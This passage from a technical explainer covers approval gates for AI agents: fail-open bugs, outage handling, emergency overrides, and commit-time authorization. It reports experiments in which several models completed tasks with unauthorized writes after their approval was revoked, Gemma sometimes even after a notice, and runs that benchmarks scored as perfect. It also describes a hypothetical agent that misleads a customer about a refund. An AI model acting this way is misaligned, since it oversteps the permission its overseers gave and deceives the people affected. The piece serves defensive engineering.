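The third row also requires a deadline. AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts among its common mistakes, because they leave agents stalled indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. A gate without a timeout still prevents the write, but nobody learns that the task has stopped, and the agent may be holding reserved budget that other agents need. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes a workflow that notifies a reviewer, waits for a set time, and escalates if the reviewer doesn't respond, so that a legitimate action isn't blocked without anyone noticing.

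### Failing open by accident

Few developers would deliberately let a payment through because a server had crashed. But ordinary code can easily do it:

```
def check(call):
    decision = "allow"
    try:
        if policy_server.forbids(call):
            decision = "refuse"
    except Exception:
        log("policy check failed")
    return decision
```

This function combines the common habits of starting with a default value and catching errors so that the program doesn't crash. When the policy server is down, contacting it raises an error. The function logs the error and returns the default, "allow". Programmers call this swallowing an exception. A safer version starts with "refuse" and changes to "allow" only after the server has explicitly permitted the call.

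Some products are permissive by default. In Cursor, developers can write hooks that run before a tool call and can block it. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, a hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2. If it exits with any code other than 0 or 2, Cursor treats the hook as failed and lets the action proceed. A script that crashes because of a typo usually exits with code 1, so Cursor would run the command the script was supposed to check. The `failClosed` setting reverses this, but it is off by default. For one type of hook, Cursor also accepts the reply "ask" but doesn't enforce it, so a developer who relies on that reply has no approval gate.

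In codex-cli-sdk, a small third-party library for Codex, an event similarly passes through unchanged by default if a hook takes too long. A comment in the source code describes this as safe for hooks that record logs or metrics, which is true, since a slow logger shouldn't stop an agent's work. The danger is that a developer will use the same hook as a gate and keep the default.

Users disagree about what an unclear reply should mean. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a report on Cursor's forum, a user described a hook that tried to refuse a command but sent a malformed reply, and Cursor ran the command. The user wanted Cursor to refuse, or at least to ask. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, another user complained that a version from May 2026 had started to block commands when a hook returned an empty reply, which earlier versions had treated as permission. That user wanted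 the old behaviour back. These individual reports are weak evidence of how often gates fail, but they are a good reason to test a gate again after every update.

A developer can test this by replacing the approver with a fake one that gives each of the five replies in turn. The write should happen only after the first reply. The test should use the complete product, because a gate can also fail by never running. The user who wrote *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* had turned on failClosed, and the hook refused correctly when the user ran it by hand. But during real sessions, Cursor's command-line version apparently never started the hook. The setting had no effect because a hook that never starts can't report a failure. Keeping write credentials away from the agent, as GitHub does, would protect against this fault.

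### Refused or unable to decide

A gate that fails closed holds the write whether a reviewer refused it or nobody could decide, but the agent should respond differently in each case. Bhardwaj and colleagues draw this distinction for their completion check, which returns one of three verdicts and judges finished work rather than permission to act.

| Verdict | Meaning | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
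| Pass | The check read the work, and the work meets the condition | Ends the run as done |
| Reject | The check read the work, and the work doesn't meet the condition | Tells the agent and lets it try again |
| Incapacity | The check couldn't form an opinion | Stops the run with an error |

The two failures can look alike. Suppose the check reads a file and finds that it isn't valid JSON, a standard text format for data. If the agent was supposed to write that file, the verdict should be reject, because the agent can fix it. If the file contains the check's own reference data, which the agent isn't allowed to change, the verdict should be incapacity, because another attempt can't help. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore base the verdict on who owns the file, which the developer recorded before the run in the list of files that the agent must not touch.

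They had made this mistake themselves. In 24 of their own checks, an empty or malformed file from the agent returned a result of incapacity, so the run ended when the agent could have corrected the file. Because of the same mistake, 84 of 233 deliberately damaged test cases were recorded as "not judged" and left out of the error rate, which looked perfect partly because the hard cases were missing.

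Approval gates should also distinguish problems the agent can fix from those it can't. If an agent requests a refund for an order that doesn't exist, it can correct the order number, so the gate should refuse and give the reason. If the policy server is down, no change to the request will help, so the gate should report that it couldn't decide.

If a gate reports an outage as a refusal, the model will typically look for another way to do the task. When the task is a refund, it might send the customer a discount code instead, and may tell them that the company has declined the refund when nobody has considered it. A harness that makes the opposite mistake, treating a refusal as an outage, will resubmit the request until somebody approves it. If each review has an independent 60% chance of catching a bad request, a bad request submitted up to three times gets through 78% of the time.

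### Pausing the run

Telling the model about an outage can also start a new loop. An agent that retries every 5 seconds makes 120 attempts during a ten-minute outage, which costs more than $3 at the cached prices in the first section. If requests reach the reviewer's queue but replies don't reach the agent, the reviewer may later find 120 requests for the same refund and approve two of them.

The harness can avoid this by dealing with the outage itself:

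1. It keeps the exact call that needs approval and doesn't call the model again.
2. It asks the approver again after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. It uses the same identifier each time, so that the queue holds only one request. These 31 seconds use no tokens.
3. If there is still no answer, it tries a second reviewer.
4. If that fails too, it saves the state of the run and ends the process. It can also release any allowance reserved for the write, because the write never started.
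5. It notifies a person. UT Austin's slides recommend including the reason for the stop, a snapshot of the current state and the proposed next action, prepared but not executed.
6. When a decision arrives, it resumes the same run, after checking that the approval still fits the facts.

OpenAI's SDK already returns a saved state when a call needs approval, so developers mainly have to add the retries, the deadline and the notification. Bhardwaj and colleagues also treat a pending approval as a pause, separate from the three verdicts. Their harness suspends the whole job without recording it as finished or failed.

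The harness should return a real refusal to the model with the reason, since the agent may have a harmless alternative. But it should also count refusals and, after a few, go back to asking a person, as Claude Code does after three in a row. If nobody is available, the harness should stop the run.

### When refusing does harm

Failing closed makes every gated write depend on the approval service. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a Cursor user who had turned on failClosed described an internal fault that intermittently kept a hook from starting. When this happened, Cursor blocked the agent's shell commands, even though the hook itself worked. The agent could still edit files. Most commands blocked by such a fault are presumably harmless.

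In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci argues more fundamentally that Saltzer and Schroeder could treat refusal as safe because they assumed that people use computers to obtain information. Someone refused a file has the same information as before, but refusing a command to physical equipment leaves it doing whatever it was doing, which may be dangerous.

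One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. A network attack cut the heaters off from their central server, and they rebooted repeatedly to restore the connection until the heating shut off. Residents were cold for a week before somebody disconnected the system and reconnected it behind a firewall. Massacci also compares the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash to a denied request for access, because the pilots tried to take control from software that was acting on faulty sensor readings. That comparison seems loose, since no approval service was involved. The heating case fits well because the damage came from the heaters' retry loop when they couldn't reach the server.

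Some current agents have tasks in which waiting for approval does harm. An agent that finds a leaked password, for example, may need to disable it, and every minute without approval gives an attacker more time to use it.

How much failing closed costs depends partly on how often the gate is down. If the gate is available a share *a* of the time, and each request meets an independent chance of failure, a task with *n* gated writes meets no outage with probability

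*aⁿ*

| Gate availability | 10 gated writes | 50 gated writes | 200 gated writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

If an approval gate works 99.9% of the time, about one in 20 tasks with 50 gated writes would hit at least one gate failure.

The table probably greatly overstates how many tasks would stop, though. If failures are independent, a single retry almost eliminates them. Both attempts would fail one time in a million, so only about one in 20,000 tasks with 50 writes each would get stuck. But real failures tend to cluster in longer outages. An availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If all of it came in one outage, a ten-minute task started at a random moment would have roughly a 0.12% chance of overlapping with it. That outage would, however, stop all the agents running at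 the time.

Human reviewers are available much less than servers. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week is present for 24% of the week. A gate that allows writes when this reviewer doesn't respond would provide no review on nights and weekends, when unattended agents are most likely to be running. The case for failing open is therefore much weaker when a reviewer is missing than when a server has a brief fault.

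For a particular type of write, the operator can compare the two costs. As in the earlier formula for approval gates, *b* is the share of bad writes, *r* the share of those that the reviewer catches and *L* the average loss from one. Let *d* be the cost of delaying a good write. During an outage, failing open is cheaper if

*(1 − b)·d > b·r·L*

With the earlier figures, one write in 200 is bad and the reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones. If a wrong edit costs $40 to repair, failing open is cheaper when delaying a good edit costs more than 18 cents. If a wrong deletion costs $100,000, failing open is cheaper only when delaying a good deletion costs more than $452. An operator who couldn't survive the larger loss should hold the deletion even then, because the formula is based only on averages.

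### How Kubernetes lets the operator choose

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can send a request to an outside program called an admission webhook for approval before it creates, changes or deletes an object. The operator sets a failure policy for each webhook, which determines what happens if the webhook doesn't work. "Fail", the default, rejects the request, and "Ignore" lets it through.

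Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends that webhooks that modify requests, for example by filling in a missing setting, should fail open. A separate check then rejects any final result that breaks the rules. An outage of the first webhook therefore doesn't block requests that were already correct. A developer could treat an agent's emails the same way. If the program that adds a legal notice to each email is down, emails that already contain the notice can still go out, provided that a final check stops the rest.

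Failing closed can also keep a system from repairing itself. Suppose a webhook must approve every new program, including its own replacement. If it crashes, nothing can approve the replacement, so the webhook stays down. Two webhooks that check each other can get stuck in the same way. Cisco warns that one failed request can keep essential Kubernetes components from starting, and the failure can then spread to the whole cluster. The remedy is to exempt the components the gate needs from approval. A company whose agent maintains its servers has the same problem if restarting the approval server requires approval from that server.

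Some suppliers also let the final check fail open. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* recommends this for checks that apply to every object in a cluster, along with monitoring to find whatever got through during an outage. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, which covers an older version of a tool for scaling programs up and down, also describes "Ignore" as the default. Failing open is reasonable when an operator can find a bad object afterwards and remove it. It would be a poor policy for agents that make payments or send email, because finding the mistake afterwards doesn't reverse it.

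### Keeping part of the work going

An operator can set different policies for different calls. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* describes an open-source gateway that checks agents' tool calls. If its queue of audit records is full, the gateway denies high-risk calls and any that would change data, because it couldn't record them, but it still allows low-risk reads. If the gateway itself is unreachable, its client library denies every call, including reads.

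An agent that can still read may be able to finish its research and prepare the writes for later approval. The harness has to check each call, not just the tool's name, because a shell command can either read or write. AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, allows a call when that particular use of the tool only reads.

Low-risk writes can continue if a person has approved them in advance through a standing rule. Claude Code starts unattended runs in manual mode by default and denies calls that need approval unless an allow rule covers them or the developer has supplied another way to approve them. Standing rules help in an outage only if the harness can read them without contacting the failed server. Kubernetes recommends built-in rules over webhooks where possible, which also leaves one fewer server to fail. Operators should combine standing rules with a write cap, because nobody may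 be watching during the outage.

For the customer-service agent in the earlier sections, the policy might look like this:

| Type of call | While the approver is unreachable |
|---|---|
| Looking up an order | Continues |
| Correcting an address, with the old one saved | Continues, up to 10 per task |
| Refunding $180 | Waits |
| Deleting a customer's account | Waits, unless a person uses an emergency override |
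| Disabling a leaked password | Continues under a narrow rule approved in advance |

The last row addresses Massacci's objection. Disabling a password can lock out a legitimate user, but restoring access is usually easy. The rule should cover only that action, so that the agent can't use an emergency to justify any other write.

An emergency override lets an authorised person release a write when the normal approver is unavailable. Security engineers call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* uses an emergency exit with an alarm to illustrate fail-safe defaults. The door keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave, and the alarm makes it hard to use unnoticed. UT Austin's slides call for overrides to have stronger proof of identity, a log and a review afterwards.

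For a refund or deletion, an override could work like this:

1. A person signs in with a separate emergency login, which the agent can't reach.
2. They see the exact write and enter a reason for releasing it.
3. The software records the person, the write and the reason before it does anything else. If it can't save the record, it refuses.
4. It releases that one write. The gate stays closed for all others.
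5. Somebody else reviews the decision on the next working day.

The override shouldn't use the same server, login system or log as the normal gate, or one outage could disable both. The operator should test the override now and then, because a login unused for a year may not work when needed. If staff use the override every week, the gate is probably too unreliable or covers writes that don't need approval.

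## Whether an approval still holds when the write happens

An approval can be out of date by the time the agent uses it, even when the approver answers promptly. Suppose a release manager approves deploying build 214 of a web shop to production and leaves the rest to an agent.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager approves the deployment of build 214 |
| 10:01 | The agent reads the approval and starts preparing the release |
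| 10:06 | The manager hears that the payment provider is having problems and revokes the approval |
| 10:09 | The agent sends the deployment, the deployment service confirms that build 214 is unchanged, and the build goes live |

The agent had read a genuine approval, and the service's check passed because revoking an approval does not change the build. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a similar case to show that an agent can complete its task and report success without permission for what it did.

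Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the example it lasts eight minutes, from 10:01 to 10:09, and a revocation during that time has no effect. Ordinary programs have such gaps too, but they usually last a fraction of a second. An agent's gaps are longer because the model has to read one result and write the next call, and sometimes the run also waits for a person.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made a first attempt to measure these gaps in agents. They took 66 banking, travel, Slack and office tasks from an existing test suite, and judged that in 56 of them an agent would read something and later act as if it hadn't changed. They tried three remedies on an agent using GPT-4o: rewording the user's request, monitoring for risky pairs of calls, and merging such pairs into one tool. Together these reduced the share of runs with a gap from 12% to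 8%, and the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

With 66 tasks, the drop from 12% to 8% is about three tasks, which could easily be chance. The shorter gap is a clearer result, but merging works only if the software can identify which calls belong together, and the monitor detected just 14% of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans. The study covered data that changed, such as a calendar, but not withdrawn approvals.

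### When to check

The number of writes an agent makes after its permission is revoked depends mostly on when the software checks that permission. Suppose an agent works for eight hours and writes every 30 seconds, and somebody revokes its permission at a random moment.

| Policy | Further writes on average | Further writes at most |
|---|---|---|
| Check once, at the start of the run | 480 | 960 |
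| Credential that lasts 60 minutes | 60 | 120 |
| Credential that lasts 5 minutes | 5 | 10 |
| Check before each tool call, 2 seconds before the write | 0.07 | 1 |
| Check at the commit point | 0 | 0 |

A credential is a token that the agent's software presents to a service to prove that it may act. The figures assume that services accept any unexpired credential without asking whoever issued it, so a revocation only prevents the next renewal. If a credential lasts *T* and the agent makes a write every *w*, a revocation at a random moment finds half the lifetime left on average, and the expected number of further writes is

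*T / 2w*

For values of 60 minutes and 30 seconds, the result is 60. Shortening the credential lifetime to 5 minutes reduces the result to 5, but the agent then needs 96 credentials in eight hours instead of 8.

With a check before each call, a write gets through only if the revocation falls in the two seconds between the check and the write, which happens about one time in 15. This is almost as good as a check at the commit point when each call makes one quick write, as the example assumes. But if a call starts a script that makes a write every 30 seconds for ten minutes, a revocation just after the check lets about 20 more writes through. A check at the commit point would stop every write that had not already committed.

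### Permissions that end with the work

Short-lived credentials are still useful because they expire even if nobody remembers to revoke them. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, would have each credential expire by the end of the task it was issued for. Each renewal would recheck the agent's current permissions and could not extend the task's maximum duration or restore a permission the agent has lost. The token the PocketOS agent found on the disk would have been harmless if it had expired with the job it was made for.

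*Lingering Authority* (2026) goes further, describing a system that ends a permission when the agent finishes the step that needed it. In its example, a coding agent has to pass a new setting from one file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file and gets access to the second only when it reaches that step. Once the agent finishes the step, the system refuses any request that uses that permission, even though the task is still running.

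An expiry time can't ensure that an approval still holds when the write happens. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may still be valid after the task is complete, or may expire halfway through it. They add that a typical permission to send email doesn't include the recipient or the purpose. Even a credential that lasts one minute would therefore let an agent send the wrong email.

### Approving one exact write

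An approval therefore has to identify the write it covers. UT Austin's slides show how a developer can build this:

1. The software prepares the whole write without executing it, including the target, the values, the recipients and the facts that must hold. For the deployment, these would include the build, the production server and the version now running there.
2. It computes a fingerprint of this description, which changes if any part of it changes.
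3. The reviewer sees the description and approves it. The approval contains the fingerprint, the reviewer's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a number that works only once.
4. Just before the write, the software computes the fingerprint again, compares it with the approved one, checks the facts and uses up the number.
5. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request. It never stretches the old approval to fit.

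The software must also send exactly the request that it checked. Silverlock notes that DPoP, a standard way of tying a token to its rightful holder, covers a web request's address and type but not its contents. A refund could therefore change from $18 to $180 without invalidating the proof. He proposes freezing a copy of the complete request, then checking and sending that same copy.

Published faults suggest that developers often get this wrong. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults that suppliers have since fixed in three agent products, Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the write, although nothing had changed since the reviewer gave it. For example, a reviewer approved a command, but the product ran it with different arguments, in another folder or on another machine. In the other five, the product still relied on the approval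 after a change, such as a new version of an approved script or a stricter policy.

A later check for revocation would not have helped in the 12 cases, because the approvals were still in force. Of the other five, only the stricter-policy case looks much like a withdrawn permission. The advisories are therefore better evidence for binding an approval to an exact write than for checking whether somebody has revoked it. They also can't show how common either fault is, since 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw and the collection includes only published faults. Revocation faults do occur in related software, though. In 2024, the build system Jenkins fixed one that let users rerun a script after its approval had been revoked.

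The frameworks that Santos-Grueiro examined differ in what they check when a tool runs. LangChain's approval feature and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, don't recheck the approval or outside facts. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to the particular call and a fingerprint of its arguments, which would catch a change to the arguments but not to a file.

### Current facts that do not belong together

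In the deployment example, the build was unchanged but the approval was gone. An approval can also remain in place after the file it covers has changed. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several coding sessions share files. One session requested approval to change a file. While that request was waiting, a second session got approval for its own change and saved a newer version. When the reviewer released the first change, the system confirmed that the user, path, operation type and permission were valid. It didn't check the file's version, so the old change overwrote the newer work.

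In one live run, Zhang and colleagues recorded an approval that no longer held when the write happened, which shows that this can happen but not how often. They then tied each approval to the version the reviewer had seen, and the system blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites in a controlled test.

Santos-Grueiro shows that a write can pass two checks, one for a live approval and one for the current version, even when no live approval covers that version. Suppose Ann approves publishing version 7 of a price list. Somebody edits the list, which becomes version 8. Ben approves version 8, notices a wrong price and withdraws his approval. Ann's approval is still live and version 8 is current, so both checks pass, although Ann approved only version 7.

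| Approval | Is it live? | Is it for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Ben's, for version 8 | No | Yes |
| Any approval on record, each question asked separately | Yes | Yes |

Software that asks the two questions separately will publish the list with the wrong price. It checks that for every condition there is some approval that meets it, when it should check that there is some approval that meets every condition. In symbols, with *J* for an approval and *s* for a condition, the faulty check is

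*for all s, there is a J that meets s*

and the correct one is

*there is a J that meets all s*

The simplest fix is to store the version number inside the approval, so that Ann's approval can never count for version 8. If several services supply the facts, each can label its statement with the approval it belongs to, and the software can reject any set of statements whose labels differ. None of the 17 advisories involved this fault, and Santos-Grueiro demonstrated it only in cases built for the purpose. It could plausibly occur wherever approvals and versions are kept in separate systems.

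The correct check also avoids some needless refusals. If Carla had approved version 8 too, the list could go out on her approval, whatever had happened to Ann's and Ben's.

### Five conditions at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro calls the full requirement commit-time authorization. When the write happens, a single approval and the facts attached to it must meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires for build 214 |
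|---|---|
| Grant | The manager's approval is live and names this deployment |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold, such as the version now running in production |
| Dependencies | Work that had to come first, such as the tests, has finished |
| Binding | The request matches the approved build, target and settings exactly |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the part of the run that sent the request |

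A policy must always require the grant and the binding, but it can leave out any of the other three that don't apply. In the example at the start of this section, the grant fails at 10:09, and the other four may well hold.

CommitGate, the program that Santos-Grueiro built to apply these conditions, works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a write and names the approvals that might cover it. It can't create or alter an approval.
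2. CommitGate collects signed statements from the services that own the facts, such as the approval service and the deployment service.
3. It looks for one approval that meets all five conditions. If it finds none, it refuses, and reports whether evidence was missing or out of date.
4. The service that makes the write repeats the check and makes the write as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

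In the fourth step, the service holds a lock while it checks the approval and writes, so the approval can't be revoked between the two. If a revocation comes before the lock is taken, the service refuses the write. A later revocation has to wait for the lock and is too late to stop the write.

In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro kept approvals and the records to be changed in separate services and revoked the approval at different moments. The table shows what happened to the write. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs, because the outcome depended on the checks and not on the model.

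| Check | Revoked before the check | Revoked between the check and the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied |
| Version check as part of the write | Applied | Applied |
| Fresh look at approval and version, then the write | Refused | Applied |
| CommitGate with a single-use pass | Refused | Refused |

The version check was part of the write, but it failed in both columns because it tested the wrong fact. The fresh look covered the right facts but left a gap before the write.

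Santos-Grueiro also used the proof checker Lean to verify that, in a mathematical model, every write made this way has a complete, current justification. The proof assumes that all writes go through the protected service and that the policy lists every fact that matters. If the policy didn't list the payment provider's status as a fact the deployment depends on, the service wouldn't notice a change in it. According to Santos-Grueiro, Shu rebuilt the method and found invalid writes in 44.5% of cases in a set of attacks. Santos-Grueiro replies that the rebuilt version used a different policy and service, and that the attacks also tested properties he doesn't claim for his method. The dispute suggests that the method's results depend a good deal on how developers set it up.

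### What models do when permission changes

A simpler remedy would be to tell the agent that the approval has been revoked and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that ended in a write. The instructions allowed the write only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, whoever controlled the approval or some other fact changed it. In one setup, the agent received no signal of the change. In another, it received a notice with its next result, and in a third, it had a tool throughout the task for looking up the current status.

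Each task had two changes, so each model had 36 runs in each condition. The table shows how many runs had the agent complete the task with an unauthorized write, on a service that didn't check.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
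| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests.)

Without a signal, all five models mostly completed the task with an unauthorized write. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not have discovered the change. The other 14 are a fairer test, since the agent could have found the change by rereading the record before writing. GPT still made unauthorized writes in 8 of the 14, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

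Notices worked very well for GPT, Sonnet and Fable, but helped Qwen and Gemma less. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent the write together with the preparation step, so the notice arrived too late. Gemma more often went ahead with the write after receiving a notice. Among the pairs of runs in which Gemma had behaved identically up to the change and the notice came in time, it still made 8 unauthorized writes out of 32.

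The status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none, so developers who offer such a tool should have the harness call it before each write and pass the result to the model.

These results are the best evidence in favour of warnings for revoked approvals, but 36 runs are too few to show that a model always obeys. Sonnet's true failure rate could be as high as about 10% despite its perfect score. The tasks were synthetic, and the instructions stated the rule clearly.

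Sometimes notifying the model of a change can't help because the model has no further turn before the write. LangChain's approval feature pauses the run after the model requests a write, then executes the write directly once it is approved. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the facts behind it during that pause. The standard version still applied all 28 pending writes, while a version with the added checks refused all 28.

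### Revoked approvals in coding tasks

The OpenHands experiment is closer to real work. Agents fixed two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, then tested and published the code. The service that received the code kept separate permissions for production and staging. In some runs, Santos-Grueiro silently revoked the production permission after the agent had read it.

With a service that checked only that the target was unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs where permission had been revoked. With the protected service, none of the 12 revoked writes went through, and all 12 writes in runs without a revocation did. This is expected, because only the protected service checked the permission. The code passed its tests in every run, so a developer who judged the runs by test results alone would have found nothing wrong.

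The experiment is more informative about what agents do after a refusal. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, the agent published to staging, for which it had a separate permission, and in the other it stopped. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so this is no evidence that agents will find a safe alternative by themselves. It does show that refusing a write needn't waste the whole run. (Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their results reveal little.)

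Standard benchmarks can miss unauthorized writes. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked the permission just before the first write. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma still made the write in all 12 runs, and the benchmark's scoring program gave each run full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

### When another service holds the approval

A service can check an approval and make a write in one step if it stores both the approval and the record being written. But companies often keep approvals in one system and deployments in another. The deployment service could query the approval service first, but the approval might change before the write happens.

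Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use pass. The approval service checks the approval and issues a short-lived pass for that exact write. The deployment service then checks the pass and uses it up in the same step as the write.

Revoking an approval does not by itself cancel a pass that the approval service has already issued. In a test with a simulated clock, the service issued a pass at tick 10 that expired at tick 12, and the pass still worked after a revocation at tick 11. The zero for commit-point checks in the earlier table therefore holds only if one service keeps both records or the approval service can cancel a pass. Otherwise, a write may follow a revocation by as much as the pass's lifetime plus any difference between the two services' clocks.

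A shorter pass lifetime narrows this gap but can make valid writes fail. When 16 workers on a desktop computer shared one client program, the median delay between getting a pass and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost no pass with a 100-millisecond lifetime worked. With a separate program for each worker on two cloud machines, about 97% of writes to separate records succeeded within 100 milliseconds, and practically all did within 300. A developer should probably measure this delay and set the lifetime somewhat above it.

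The checks take little time. CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to decide whether to allow a write than a simpler program that makes the same checks, so that figure doesn't include the time the checks take. The whole process, from the request through the pass to the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which would hardly slow an agent that makes three or four model calls a minute.

### How often a person has to approve again

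The main practical objection to re-validation is that it could produce more approval requests, and people who receive too many stop reading them. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who have to reauthorize too often grant broad, indefinite permissions instead.

Software can check an approval just before the write without interrupting anyone. A person has to review the write again only if the approval has expired or a fact it relied on has changed. The number of new approval requests therefore depends on how many facts the developer ties to each approval.

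Suppose changes to a record arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and a write waits *t* hours between approval and commit. The chance that at least one change arrives in the meantime is

*1 − e^(−λt)*

If a customer record changes twice an hour on average and the write waits half an hour, an approval tied to the whole record fails about 63% of the time and has to be requested again. If only one change in 20 affects the fields that matter to the write, an approval tied to just those fields fails about 5% of the time.

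Santos-Grueiro's tests show the same effect. The protected services refused all nine writes that followed a harmless change when approvals depended on a counter that went up with every change to a service, but allowed all nine when approvals depended only on relevant facts. Both versions refused the six writes that had lost their permission.

An agent can also invalidate its own approvals. In another test, each of the five models requested two changes to the same ticket at once, and the reviewer approved both for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the protected service refused the second, while the standard version applied it. The refusal would frustrate a reviewer who meant to approve both changes. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request, and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Here, the reviewer could approve both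 changes as a single write that either succeeds completely or does nothing.

The check ignores any fact that isn't on the list, so with a shorter list it can miss more changes. That is probably fine for a write that is easy to reverse, but for a payment or a deletion, an occasional unnecessary approval request seems better than a missed change.

### Services that cannot check

The other serious objection is that many services cannot check an approval as part of a write. Some web services accept a conditional request, which they carry out only if the record is still at a given version. This prevents the write from overwriting newer work, but it doesn't check whether the approval still holds. An outside payment processor, for example, has no access to a company's approval records.

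A company can then put its own server in front of the outside service and move the commit point there. For a payment, this might work as follows:

1. Only the company's server holds the credential for the payment processor, so the agent has to go through it.
2. The server keeps the approvals in its own database. In one step, it checks the approval and marks the payment as released.
3. It sends the payment, with an idempotency key in case the reply gets lost.
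4. If somebody tries to revoke the approval before step 2, the server refuses the payment. If they try afterwards, it tells them that they are too late.

A revocation in the few moments between the release and the payment comes too late to stop the payment, as with the queued requests that Zhu and Wang describe. But the person who tried to revoke the approval learns at once that the payment was released, and can ask for a refund instead of assuming they stopped it.

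Santos-Grueiro's connection to LangChain needed only 187 lines of code, but a developer setting this up also has to decide which facts each approval depends on and block every route that bypasses the server. That effort is hard to justify for an agent that edits files in a private copy, where a credential that expires with the task is probably enough. But if an agent pays suppliers all night, a 60-minute credential could allow dozens of payments after somebody had tried to stop them.
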